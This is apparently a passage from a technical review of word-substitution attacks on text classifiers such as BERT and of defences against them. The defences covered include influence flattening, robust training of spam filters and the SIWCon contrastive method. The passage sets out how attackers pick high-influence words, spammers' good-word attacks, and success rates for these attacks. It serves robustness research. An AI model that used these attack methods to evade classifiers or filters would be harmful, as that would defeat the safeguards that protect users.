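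Their robustness measure covers the whole vocabulary. It is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which the word cannot flip the text at any position, and it follows directly from the flip capabilities:

robustness = 1 − average flip capability over all words in the vocabulary

An exact measurement takes a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of about 30,000 words, a 43-word news item has 1.3 million altered versions. Measuring one BERT classifier per dataset took 197 hours on a graphics processor for news and 115 hours for film reviews.

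| | News (AG News) | Film reviews (MR) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that 95% of words can flip | at least 6.5% | at least 12.4% |
| Texts that the top 0.1% of words can flip | up to 38.7% | up to 49.4% |
| Robustness | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Average flip capability (100% minus robustness) | 9.1% | 16.2% |

The top 0.1% is about 30 words, and the strongest of them could flip almost half of the film reviews. These figures make the classifier look worse than it is, because the researchers counted every flip without checking that the altered text kept its meaning or read naturally. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in a one-line review, for example, should change the label.

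They then built an attack with those checks. It takes the 50 words with the highest flip capability, tries them at every position, and scores the successful versions for similarity and fluency. It succeeded on 82.7% of news items and 93.5% of film reviews, changing one word in each. Human judges thought that 87% of its altered news items and 93% of its altered reviews kept their original label, against 80% and 69% for TextFooler's. The attacker chooses the 50 words once for the whole dataset and never ranks the words of the text under attack. Choosing them requires the classifier's gradients, so an outsider who can only send queries could not choose them this way.

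### The word taken out and the word put in

A substitution does two things to a text. It removes a word that was there, and it adds one that was not. The deletion measure of influence can describe both. Suppose an attacker replaces the word w with the word v. Deleting v from the altered text leaves the same words as deleting w from the original, so the two steps add up exactly:

fall in probability = influence of w in the original text − influence of v in the altered text

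Both influences are measured on the probability of the correct label. In the earlier example, the model might give "negative" a probability of 0.90 with "terrible" in the review, 0.88 with the word deleted and 0.60 with "horrific" in its place. The influence of "terrible" is then 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02, and the influence of "horrific" is 0.60 − 0.88 = −0.28, so "horrific" counts against the correct label. The probability of "negative" falls by 0.02 − (−0.28) = 0.30, and nearly all of the fall comes from the new word.

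Removing the original word and inserting a new one both seem to contribute to the flip capabilities. Most words in a vocabulary have nothing to do with films, yet 95% of words could flip at least an eighth of the reviews. For words unrelated to films, removing the original word probably caused most of the flips. The strongest words flipped up to four times as many reviews, and that difference must come largely from the words themselves.

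Flattening directly addresses the word an attacker removes, because it lowers the influence of words in the training texts, but it addresses the word inserted in its place only indirectly. If no word in the original or the altered text has an influence greater than 0.02 in either direction, one substitution can lower the probability by at most 0.04. For this limit to hold, influence must also stay low in the texts the attacker writes, including those with words that were rare or absent in training.

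### Attacking the words in random order

To test whether the importance ranking matters, Yoo and colleagues shuffled the order in which the attack tried words and changed nothing else. The attacker still tried all the permitted candidates for each word and kept the best one. They attacked BERT and a recurrent network, taking replacements from nearby embeddings, HowNet (a database that describes words by units of meaning) or WordNet (a database of synonyms). Each cell below gives the attack success rate with TextFooler's deletion ranking, then with a random order.

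| Model and dataset | Nearby embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 33.7% → 29.9% | 91.9% → 72.3% | 54.3% → 53.9% |
| BERT, MR | 17.0% → 17.6% | 53.6% → 48.8% | 54.0% → 53.4% |
| BERT, SNLI | 18.5% → 18.3% | 84.8% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 46.2% |
| Recurrent network, Yelp reviews | 49.1% → 47.4% | 95.2% → 88.3% | 75.3% → 74.6% |
| Recurrent network, MR | 36.2% → 34.4% | 80.2% → 68.0% | 72.0% → 71.8% |

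The attacker lost 3.7 percentage points on average by using the random order, and less than one point in seven of the fifteen cases. The large losses were all in attacks with HowNet, and reached 12.2 points for the recurrent network on MR and 19.6 points for BERT on Yelp. These attacks had to keep the whole text similar to the original, so an attacker who started with unimportant words may have used up the permitted change before reaching the important ones. That can't be the full explanation, because the attacks with WordNet had a similar limit and lost almost nothing.

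Attacking words in random order also saves the queries needed to rank them. With nearby embeddings, successful attacks on BERT took 61 queries on Yelp instead of 189, and 12 on MR instead of 29. Yoo and colleagues found that random order did better than deletion ranking when the attacker had very few queries and worse when the attacker had more, and concluded that the order matters.

Accounting for each word's replacement helped attackers about as much as ranking by influence did. Across the same fifteen cases, PWWS succeeded 3.9 points more often than deletion ranking on average. The difference was largest for BERT on MR with HowNet, where a random order succeeded on 48.8% of texts, deletion ranking on 53.6%, PWWS on 73.6%, and the greedy search without any fixed ranking on 78.6%. In that case, ranking words by influence raised the success rate by about 5 points, and also accounting for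 their replacements raised it by another 20.

Ranking words by deletion did at least as well as ranking them by gradient norm in most of the fifteen cases. For BERT on SNLI with HowNet, attacks that followed the gradient ranking succeeded on 68.4% of texts, 14 points below attacks that used a random order. Flattening methods that use the gradient norm to decide which words are influential, such as Zhan and colleagues' method, may therefore be evening out an ordering that is worse than chance at predicting where an attack will work.

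Berger and colleagues went further and randomised the replacement as well. They attacked BERT on MR and SNLI under three sets of rules. The table gives the results for the middle set, which uses the same 0.7 threshold for word similarity as TextFooler.

| Attack | Success rate, MR | Success rate, SNLI | Queries, MR | Words changed, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion ranking, best replacement | 78.8% | 88.4% | 67.5 | 20.1% |
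| Random order, best replacement | 76.7% | 87.3% | 55.0 | 22.9% |
| Random order, one random replacement per word | 33.6% | 47.3% | 8.5 | 20.4% |
| Random order, random replacements until the label flips | 63.9% | 84.5% | 17.7 | 27.9% |

Shuffling the order reduced the attacker's success by 2.1 points on MR and 1.1 on SNLI. Choosing one replacement at random instead of the best one reduced it by a further 43 and 40 points. Some of that loss came from trying so few texts, since the attacker recovered most of it by continuing to sample. Even so, the choice of replacement mattered far more than the order.

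Berger and colleagues attribute such small differences to the benchmark. Under their strictest rules, which require a word similarity of at least 0.9, the average word has only 0.72 permitted neighbours, and words that have any neighbours have 2.63 on average. With so few options, an attacker can try them all, so the order matters little. With no rules at all, nearly every method succeeded on nearly every text, so ranking the words had little room to improve the results.

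An attacker who goes through the whole text in random order still reaches the influential words, so these experiments do not show that those words are irrelevant. The order affects how many other words change first, which is why the random attack altered 22.9% of the words in MR reviews instead of 20.1%. Under a tight limit on changes, such as the 10% that Li and colleagues allow on long reviews, a random order would probably hurt the attacker more. A better test would be to stop the attacker from changing the few most influential words, and compare the result with protecting the same number of random words. Neither Yoo and colleagues nor Berger and colleagues ran that test.

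The experiments limit how much a defender can gain by hiding the influential words. If flattening only deprived attackers of a useful ranking, they could change words in random order, and their success rate would fall by a few points in most settings. Any larger gain has to come from making each change less damaging.

### Altered words after the attack

More evidence comes from detectors, programs that try to tell altered texts from clean ones. Several measure the influence of words in the text they receive. Shen and colleagues' detector calculates the influence of every word with four gradient-based methods and passes each set of scores to a small recurrent network trained to recognise attacks. If the detector flags a text, a second program replaces the most influential words with common synonyms, and the classifier labels the text again.

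Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, hide words one at a time and measure how far the vector for the whole text turns. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers on three datasets with three attacks. Hiding one of the 20 words with the largest gradients turned the vector by an average of 0.028 in altered texts and 0.014 in clean ones. They take this as a sign that altered words are more sensitive than naturally important words.

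Their control weakens that reading. When they hid 20 random words instead, the averages were 0.026 and 0.013, almost the same ratio (1.88 against 1.93). The whole altered text therefore seems to be unstable, not just the words the attacker changed. That would make sense, because an attack such as TextFooler stops as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the text near the model's decision boundary. The control is imperfect for short texts, though, since 20 random words are nearly half of an average AG News item and would include many of the altered ones.

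The gradients helped find the altered words. In Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, over 80% of those words were among the 20 with the largest gradients. The gradients also improved detection. For RoBERTa on AG News under TextFooler, the detector was right on 88.7% of texts when it used gradients to choose the words and on 77.5% when it chose them at random.

The strongest evidence that altered words have unusual influence comes from GradMask, a rival method that *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used for comparison. GradMask hides the words with the largest gradients and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. It worked best when it hid one word against three of four attacks on BERT, and two words against the fourth. Across three datasets, it had a 93.7% to 98.2% chance of scoring a random altered text above a random clean one. One or two words in an altered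 text usually matter far more than the top one or two words in a clean text.

This measures how much the attacker's replacement word influences the classifier's new, wrong label. It doesn't show that the original word had much influence. The sample is also biased towards influential replacements, because an attack succeeds by finding words that move the prediction, and Tuck and Verma, for example, used only successful attacks. The detectors do show that successful attacks tend to concentrate influence, even where it may not have been very concentrated in the original text, so a defender should measure influence on attacked texts as well as clean ones.

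Zhu and colleagues also show why influence alone is a poor way to identify harmful words. In altered texts, the words with the largest gradients are the ones the attacker changed, but in clean texts they are the ones that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a review. When GradMask hid more words, it began to remove those adjectives from clean reviews, and its false alarms rose sharply. Their own detector picks the five words that fit their context worst, using ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words, instead of gradients. Its results held steady or improved as it hid more words. Flattening does not distinguish altered words from meaningful ones, so a penalty on every word with high influence also falls on the adjectives that the classifier needs.

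## When an even spread of influence should help: the linear case

Hiding the influential words helps a defender little, so to be useful, flattening has to make each change less damaging. The effect is easiest to analyse in a linear classifier, which has one fixed weight for each word in its vocabulary and scores a text by adding up the weights of its words. Deleting a word lowers the score by that word's weight, whatever else the text contains, so the weight is the word's influence. Many spam filters of the early 2000s worked this way, and the argument for even weights comes from research on them, about ten years before the first word-substitution attacks on neural networks.

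### Good words against spam filters

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, attacked two kinds of filter. Both add up weights for the features of a message, such as the words in it, and block the message if the total is above a threshold. A naive Bayes filter sets each weight separately, from how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate email. A maximum entropy filter sets all the weights together to best predict the training labels. Lowd and Meek trained both on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate email. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter let 31% less spam through.

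In a good word attack, the spammer adds words with negative weights, which the filter associates with legitimate email, until the score drops below the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −2 lowers the score as much as deleting a word with a weight of 2.

Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that added words totalling −1 would get half of the blocked spam past either filter. The average negative weight was then almost the same in both, at −0.024 for naive Bayes and −0.023 for maximum entropy. But the strongest good word had a weight of −0.13 in the naive Bayes filter and −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter, so a spammer would need at least eight words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and could need as few as two for maximum entropy. The table gives the number of words that the most effective attacks actually needed to do this, with the number of test messages in brackets.

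| How the spammer finds good words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Tests dictionary words on the filter and keeps the first good ones | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Tests dictionary words on the filter and keeps the best ones | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The filter with more concentrated weights was slightly harder to beat when spammers had to guess which words to add, but about three times easier when they could test words against the filter. Concentration is a weakness only if the attacker can find the heavily weighted words. Guessing by adding random dictionary words even made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them.

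Lowd and Meek then retrained the maximum entropy filter with a regulariser that pulled the weights more strongly towards zero. Each attack needed 60% to 100% more words, and up to three times as many test messages, but the filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. They expected an even stronger pull to make the filter less accurate on ordinary email. This was an early test of something close to flattening, and it slowed the attacks without stopping them.

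Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. Adding the best good words to spam got 99.94% of previously blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on 5,000 extra messages in which the spam contained such words, the filter blocked within 0.15% of what it had blocked before. Spammers can look for new words, so this works only if the defender retrains faster than the spammer searches.

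### Preparing for the worst deletion

Suppose two filters each add up the weights of a message's words, subtract 3, and block the message if the result is above zero. For a three-word message, the uneven filter gives the words weights of 5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the even filter gives each word a weight of 2, so both score the message at 3.

| Words deleted | Uneven filter (5, 0.5, 0.5) | Even filter (2, 2, 2) |
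|---|---|---|
| None | 3, blocked | 3, blocked |
| The heaviest | −2, let through | 1, blocked |
| The two heaviest | −2.5, let through | −1, let through |
| One at random | blocked in 2 of 3 cases | always blocked |
| Two at random | blocked in 1 of 3 cases | never blocked |

The even filter still blocks the message after one deletion but not after two. If the spammer deletes two words at random, the even filter does worse than the uneven one, which still blocks the message whenever the heavy word remains. Even weights therefore help against a limited number of well-chosen deletions but can hurt against many random ones.

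Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, turned the first case into a training method. They assume that an opponent may delete up to K features from every message, choosing the ones whose loss does the most harm, and train the filter for that. Their starting point is the support vector machine, a linear classifier that tries to put every training message on the correct side of the threshold with a margin of at least 1. They minimise

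½ × (sum of squared weights) + C × sum over messages of max(0, 1 − margin + s)

Here s is the sum of the K largest contributions that single features make to the message's margin, and C sets how heavily errors count. With K = 0, this is the ordinary support vector machine. The message above has a margin of 3 under both filters. With K = 1, s is 5 for the uneven filter, so its loss is 1 − 3 + 5 = 3. For the even filter, s is 2 and the loss is 1 − 3 + 2 = 0. The ordinary method gives both filters a loss of 0 on this message.

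The problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the best weights, but the number of variables grows with the number of messages times the number of features. Globerson and Roweis call it feasible for about a thousand of each, far fewer than the 290,000 features in the Hotmail filters. They trained on 50 emails at a time and tested on 300, using SpamBase, a public collection with 57 word features, and a collection from an author's own mailbox with 185. On SpamBase, their filter made fewer errors than the ordinary one even when they deleted no features, perhaps because the ordinary filter overfits with only 50 emails. On the mailbox, their filter did better until they had deleted about 20 features, after which neither filter was better than always guessing the more common class.

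Those tests deleted features at random, so they are weak evidence about an attacker who chooses which features to delete, but they do give some guidance on K. When Globerson and Roweis deleted 50 random pixels from images of the digits 4 and 7, the best K was only 25, because a random deletion does less harm than the worst one. A defender who sets K to the number of changes expected from a careless attacker will probably set it too high.

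### Why dense weights resist missing and corrupted features

*Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features* (Dekel and Shamir, 2008) also changes the regulariser. An ordinary support vector machine penalises the sum of squared weights, so it will still put a very large weight on one feature if that feature predicts the label much better than the rest. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which is often used to get simple models, drops most features altogether. Dekel and Shamir instead cap every weight at the same maximum size. The filter then has to use many features to reach a confident score, so no small group of them determines the label. The cap also limits the weight the filter can give to a word that is strong evidence for a label.

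They tested the idea on artificial data with 20 ordinary features, after flipping 20% of the labels so that no classifier could predict them perfectly from those features. They then added two copies of the label as extra features. An ordinary support vector machine made no errors when one copy was missing from the test data. With both missing, its error rate was 47.7%, about the same as guessing, because it had put essentially all its weight on the copies. Their method had an error rate of 22%, close to the best possible. This result was helped by their specifying in advance that the two extra features were much more valuable than the others and that both might be missing.

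On SpamBase and the digit images, they also tested against an opponent who deletes the most useful features of each test example. The plots show that the ordinary support vector machine's errors rose steeply, while their methods performed better. The earlier experiments did not provide this evidence because they deleted features at random.

Corrupted features are a harder problem than missing ones, because a corrupted feature can count against the correct label. Dekel and Shamir show that capping the weights helps here too if the corrupted values are random and average zero. Errors in different features then partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of their number, and a hundred corrupted features do about ten times as much damage as one. The evidence from the intact features grows in proportion to their number, so it outweighs the errors in a long text with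 plenty of overlapping evidence. This assumption fails when an attacker picks each replacement word to lower the score, because the errors then all push in the same direction and a hundred of them can do a hundred times as much damage as one.

Van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, object that the worst case is rare in practice and that preparing for it takes too much computation. They instead minimise the average loss over all random corruptions of the data. With a squared-error loss, random deletion adds a penalty that they can calculate exactly. If each feature is deleted half the time and the values of the remaining features are doubled, the penalty for the three-word message is the sum of the squared weights. This is 25.5 for the uneven filter and 12 for the even one. Random deletion also pushes towards even weights, but it penalises the second-heaviest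 word as well as the heaviest.

Researchers have a measure for how even a linear filter's weights are. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, give the formula for weight evenness. Sort the d weights by absolute size, from largest to smallest, and write S(k) for the share of the total that the first k weights hold:

evenness = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(d))]

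For the uneven filter, the shares are 0.83, 0.92 and 1, so the evenness is 3 − 2.75 = 0.25. The even filter scores 1, the maximum, and a filter with all its weight on one word scores 0. Like the top-k share and entropy, this measure ignores the overall size of the weights. The same paper reports that shrinking a filter's vocabulary may let spammers evade it with fewer changes without affecting its accuracy on ordinary email.

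### The penalty depends on the attacker's budget

These methods assume an attacker who concentrates on a few features. Other attackers call for other penalties, and in a linear classifier the right one follows from simple arithmetic. Write wⱼ for the weight of feature j and δⱼ for the amount by which the attacker changes it. The score changes by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose that the attacker has a total budget B to divide among the features, so the sizes of the changes add up to at most B. Each unit spent on feature j can lower the score by |wⱼ|, so the attacker does best to spend everything on the heaviest feature:

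largest fall = B × largest |wⱼ|

Now suppose that the attacker may change every feature a little, each by at most ε. An allowance for one feature is useless elsewhere, so the attacker uses all of them:

largest fall = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A third attacker may make any changes whose squares add up to at most r², which means the vector of changes has ordinary length at most r. The largest fall in the score is then r times the square root of the sum of squared weights. The table applies the three rules to the two filters, which both start from a score of 3.

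| Attacker's limit | What sets the largest fall | Uneven filter: fall, new score | Even filter: fall, new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes add up to 1 | Largest weight | 5, −2 | 2, 1 |
| Changes have a length of 1 | Root of the sum of squares | 5.05, −2.05 | 3.46, −0.46 |
| Each feature changes by up to 0.4 | Sum of absolute weights | 2.4, 0.6 | 2.4, 0.6 |

Deleting one word changes one feature from 1 to 0, which uses a total budget of 1, so the first row matches the earlier deletion example. Flattening gains nothing in the last row because the weights add up to 6 in both filters.

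Training against either of these attackers means subtracting the largest fall it can cause from each message's margin before calculating the loss. The first attacker's penalty doesn't increase when a smaller weight is raised, until that weight equals the largest, so training uses every word that helps even a little, and the weights even out. The second attacker's penalty increases equally with every unit of weight, so a word that helps too little gets no weight.

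Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, work this out for training by small steps. They measure a feature's strength by how closely it tracks the label on average. If the strength is below ε, each step of adversarial training shrinks the feature's weight on average, and the weight shrinks faster the further the strength is below ε. With ε at 0.1, the weight of a word with a strength of 0.04 shrinks towards zero, while the weight of a word with a strength of 0.5 can keep growing. The result strictly applies only to features that are independent of the others once the label is known, which is rarely true of words.

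They then measured the effect in trained models with the Gini index, which is 0 if all features have equal influence and approaches 1 if a single feature has all of it. On SpamBase, the collection that Globerson and Roweis used, training against an attacker who could shift every feature by 0.1 raised the index by 0.17 and lowered accuracy by 0.9%. A direct penalty on the sum of absolute weights raised the index by 0.15. In neural networks for images, adversarial training raised it by 0.06 to 0.08, while the direct penalty raised it by at most 0.022. So adversarial training of this kind made influence less even in every model they tried.

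For one-layer models, Chalasani and colleagues also prove that adversarial training is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on how much the influence scores can change when the input shifts slightly. A regulariser that stabilises influence scores may therefore also concentrate them.

In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) extend the rule to networks with one hidden layer. They prove that, as the network and the data grow and the attacker's limit shrinks, a close relative of adversarial training settles on a classifier that has the lowest possible error and, among such classifiers, keeps both the network's complexity and the average size of its gradient low. As in the linear case, the attacker's limit determines how to measure the gradient's size, so a limit on each pixel leads to a penalty on the sum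 of absolute gradient values.

They checked this on much deeper image networks, which the proof does not cover. Training with a larger limit on each pixel gave gradients with smaller sums and more values near zero. Training with a limit on the overall length of the change did not make the gradients sparser. In *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) had already reached the practical conclusion that the right regulariser for linear filters of spam and malicious PDF files depends on the kind of attack.

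### Carrying the rule over to embeddings

In a neural text classifier, an attacker shifts word embeddings instead of features. If gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to word i's embedding and dᵢ is the shift in that embedding, then small shifts change the score by about g₁·d₁ + … + gₙ·dₙ, which is Roth and colleagues' first-order estimate summed over all the words. A shift of a given length lowers the score most when it points directly against the gradient, and the drop is then about its length times the gradient norm. The earlier arithmetic therefore applies with gradient norms in place of weights.

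| Limit on the shifts | Largest fall in score, for small shifts | Effect of training against it |
|---|---|---|
| The lengths add up to at most B | B × the largest gradient norm | Evens out influence |
| At most K words shift, each by up to ε | ε × the sum of the K largest norms | Evens out influence if K is small for the text |
| The whole text's shift has a length of at most r | r × the root of the sum of squared norms | Evens out influence, but less strongly |
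| Every word shifts by up to ε | ε × the sum of all the norms | Can concentrate influence |

The first row calls for a penalty on the largest gradient norm in each text:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × largest ‖gᵢ‖

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The score should be the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels, because an attacker has to close that gap. Each training step has to calculate the gradient of a gradient, so training takes longer than usual.

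A model can also lower the penalty without becoming any safer. Dividing all its scores by ten divides every gradient norm by ten and changes no label. A total shift of 6 can close a gap of 3 when the largest norm is 0.5, or a gap of 0.3 when the largest norm is 0.05. The ordinary loss discourages this scaling, since small gaps mean unconfident predictions, but anyone comparing the safety of two models should still divide each model's gap by its largest norm.

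Adversarial training on embeddings, which adds small harmful shifts during training, can therefore make influence either more or less concentrated. If the method limits each word's shift separately, the linear argument predicts that it will tend to concentrate influence on the strongest words. If it limits the length of a single shift across the whole text, it should spread influence somewhat more evenly. The idealised attacker that Shen and colleagues describe, who moves each word in proportion to its gradient, is optimal under this second kind of limit. Chalasani and colleagues and Lunk and colleagues ran their experiments on images and tabular data, so this remains a prediction for text classifiers. A defender who wants both flat influence and adversarial training should check how the training method limits its shifts, and measure concentration before and after.

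Real word-substitution attacks come closest to the second row, because the attacker can usually change only a limited number of words. Suppose two models have the same total influence, but one spreads it evenly over all the words and the other concentrates it in a few. Under the limits that Li, Xu and colleagues set, an attack on an average news item can remove 30% of the influence in the even model and all of it in the other. On an average film review, the even model loses only 10%, but on a twelve-word review with three changes allowed, it loses 25%. Flattening should therefore help most with long texts and tight limits, provided that it doesn't raise the total influence.

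### Large jumps and substitutes

The argument above treats the classifier as linear, so, like Shen and colleagues' derivation, it is unreliable for changes as large as replacing a word. Under the linear approximation, if the gradient norm is 0.1 and the replacement word is at a distance of 5, the classifier's score falls by at most 0.5. But the slope can steepen between the two embeddings, and the true fall might be 3. Penalising the slope at the original word does not limit the slope further along. The proof by Lunk and colleagues avoids this problem only by letting the limit on the attacker's perturbation shrink to zero, whereas the distance between two words does not shrink to zero.

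Interchangeable words are a problem even in a truly linear filter. In spam, "cash" can replace "money", and so can a misspelling that people can still read. Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, call this feature cross-substitution. Earlier models of spammers assumed that every change to a message takes it further from what the spammer wants to write. Li and Vorobeychik group the features that can replace one another, and penalise a swap within a group less than the older models would. In simulated attacks on emails from the energy company Enron, this greatly reduced the penalty for evading the filter, and larger groups reduced it further.

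In a linear filter, swapping one word for another lowers the score by the old word's weight minus the new word's. Suppose a filter gives both "money" and "cash" a weight of 5 and every other word 0.5. Its weights are very uneven, yet swapping "money" for "cash" doesn't change the score. Suppose another filter gives every word in a message, including "money", a weight of 2, but "cash" was not in its training data and has a weight of 0. Its weights are perfectly even on that message, yet replacing any word with an unseen one lowers the score by 2. Keeping every weight small limits how much a swap can lower the score, but when the defender knows which words are interchangeable, giving them equal weights is a more direct defence.

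Li and Vorobeychik's simplest defence replaces each group with a single feature that records whether any of its members is present. On the Enron emails, this often beat two earlier methods designed to resist adversaries. It did relatively badly on Ling-spam, another email collection, although an ordinary support vector machine already had a fairly low error rate there.

They also trained four kinds of classifier on the Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 word features, and compared the errors with and without an attacker. The number of features that gave the lowest error was generally higher under attack, because a filter with few features gives no weight to many of the words a spammer could substitute. Their second defence trains the filter against the spammer's best response, with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights that normally produces sparse filters. As they allowed the simulated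 spammer more queries, the trained filter spread its weight over more features despite that penalty.

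## Training a model to treat the loss of any word alike

A defender can even out the word weights of a linear filter directly, but a neural classifier has no fixed weight for each word, because a word's influence depends on the rest of the text. To even out influence there, Zhan and colleagues delete words from each training text and train the model to treat the shortened versions almost like the original, whichever words are missing. They add this method, SIWCon, as a regulariser to ordinary or adversarial training.

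### Making the shortened texts

For each batch of training texts, the training program takes these steps:

1. It calculates the gradient norm of every word, using the score of the correct label.
2. It puts the 40% of words with the largest norms in an influential group and the 40% with the smallest norms in an uninfluential group. The middle 20% belong to neither.
3. It makes one shortened text by deleting random words from the influential group, and another by deleting random words from the uninfluential group.
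4. It runs the original and both shortened texts through the model to get three sentence representations.
5. It calculates a contrastive loss from the representations, adds it to the ordinary loss and updates the model.

The invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" has nine words, so each group has three. Suppose "wonderful", "thin" and "acting" have the largest gradient norms, and both "the"s and one "is" have the smallest. One random draw might produce "The plot is thin but the acting is" and "plot is thin but the acting wonderful". Training then pushes the model to give the review and both shortened versions nearly the same representation, and so the same label. If it succeeds, an attacker who replaces "wonderful" gains little from removing the original word.

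The example also shows a risk. A person would not call "The plot is thin but the acting is" a positive review, but the model learns to do so. This training does no harm when a long review contains plenty of other praise, but with a short one, it teaches the model to give a verdict without evidence.

Zhan and colleagues call the method self-supervised, meaning that it doesn't use labels, but its first step needs the score of the correct label. They also don't say what share of each group they delete, so anyone repeating the work has to choose one.

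### The contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains a model with a loss that pulls the embeddings of similar examples together and pushes those of dissimilar ones apart. According to *PairCFR* (2024), researchers first proposed it for learning embeddings. The designer decides which pairs count as similar.

Meng, Dong and colleagues (2021) had already used this idea as a defence in *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks*. They pull each text towards an attacked version of itself, and report that this made BERT more robust to four attacks without any labelled data. SIWCon pulls each text towards shortened versions instead, so it needs no attack during training.

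Write xᵢ for text i in a batch of B texts, hᵢ for the version missing some high-influence words, and lᵢ for the version missing some low-influence words. The similarity score of two texts a and b is

s(a, b) = exp(cos(a, b) / τ)

Here cos(a, b) is the cosine of the angle between their sentence representations, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The temperature τ sets how steeply the score rises with similarity. The loss for text i is

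Lᵢ = −ln(pullᵢ / pushᵢ)

pullᵢ = s(hᵢ, lᵢ) + s(xᵢ, lᵢ) + s(xᵢ, hᵢ)

pushᵢ = [sum over all j of s(xᵢ, xⱼ)] + [sum over j ≠ i of s(xᵢ, lⱼ) + s(xᵢ, hⱼ)]

The full objective adds these losses for the whole batch, multiplied by a weight α, to the ordinary loss:

loss = ordinary loss + α × contrastive loss

With adversarial training, the objective also includes the ordinary loss on the altered texts.

The term s(hᵢ, lᵢ) makes words similar in influence. If the two shortened texts have the same representation, the model gives them the same probabilities, so losing influential words affects the prediction as much as losing uninfluential ones. But this term would also be high for a model whose predictions became equally bad whichever words were missing. The terms s(xᵢ, lᵢ) and s(xᵢ, hᵢ) make influence slight by keeping both shortened texts close to the original. If both match the original, they also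 match each other, so s(hᵢ, lᵢ) strengthens the pull without adding a separate goal. The push keeps the model from giving every text the same representation, which would otherwise be the easiest way to maximise the pull.

Suppose τ is 0.5. The original text has a cosine of 0.9 with the version missing uninfluential words and 0.5 with the version missing influential words, and the two shortened versions have a cosine of 0.6 with each other. The pull is 6.05 + 2.72 + 3.32 = 12.09. The comparison of the text with itself always adds e² = 7.39 to the push. If the batch has one other text, and the cosines with its three versions are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, they add 4.20. The loss is then −ln(12.09/11.59) = −0.04. If training raises the cosines of 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.8, the pull becomes 15.96 and the loss falls to −0.32. A negative loss is harmless because training depends only on how the loss changes.

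The three similarities are summed inside a logarithm, so each gets a share of the gradient equal to its share of the sum, and the closest pair gets the most. Suppose the original has a cosine of 0.99 with the version missing uninfluential words and the other two cosines are 0.90. At a temperature of 1.5, which Zhan and colleagues use for BERT, the shares are 35%, 33% and 33%. At 0.01, which they use for the recurrent network, the closest pair gets more than 99.9%. That leaves almost no gradient for the version missing influential words, which has to move most for flattening to work.

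The push also applies regardless of label. In a batch of 32 reviews with balanced labels, about half of the other 31 share a given review's label, and the loss pushes those away just as it does reviews with the opposite label. The ordinary loss works against this by pulling favourable reviews to the same side of the decision boundary.

A year before SIWCon, Zhan, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the Inconsistency Between Word Saliency and Model Confidence*, described something very like SIWCon's goal as a fault. They found that a model can give nearly the same representation to versions of a sentence that are missing words of different influence. They called this a collapse, and argued that it hides which words are important and makes the model harder to interpret. SIWCon, which has the same first author, trains for similar representations to make attacks harder. This may be a drawback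 for a defender who also wants to explain the model's decisions.

### Settings

The batch size was 32 for every model, but the other settings differed greatly. The last column is calculated from the two before it and is proportional to the total pull on the three similarities.

| Model | Learning rate | Weight α | Temperature τ | α/τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.01 | 120 |
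| Convolutional network (TextCNN) | 0.001 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 24 |
| BERT | 0.00003 | 0.005 | 1.5 | 0.0033 |

The pull is about 36,000 times weaker in BERT than in the recurrent network, yet BERT gained the most from SIWCon. The pull in the recurrent network is unevenly distributed, but its strength may make up for this, since even a tiny share of it is larger than anything BERT receives. That so light a penalty changed BERT so much is still surprising, and is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

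Zhan and colleagues tested SIWCon with different penalty weights (α) and temperatures, using BERT on the MR dataset. It improved robustness at every setting they tried. Temperature affected clean accuracy more than α did. BERT tended to be more robust when α was small, which is odd if flattening protects the model, because a larger α should flatten word influence more. The reason is unclear because they do not report how flat word influence was at each α.

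As the batch size grew, SIWCon reduced clean accuracy less and tended to improve robustness more. Zhan and colleagues suspect that this is because a larger batch gives each text more texts to be pushed away from. In a batch of 32, each text is compared with 31 others in three versions each, or 93 comparisons, and a batch of 64 would provide 189.

Shortened texts also make training slower. If the program scores the words again at every step, each text needs three forward and four backward passes instead of one of each, so training takes roughly three to four times as much computation as usual. Large batches of long texts also take a lot of memory, because the program must keep all three versions of every text until it has calculated the loss.

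### Accuracy under attack

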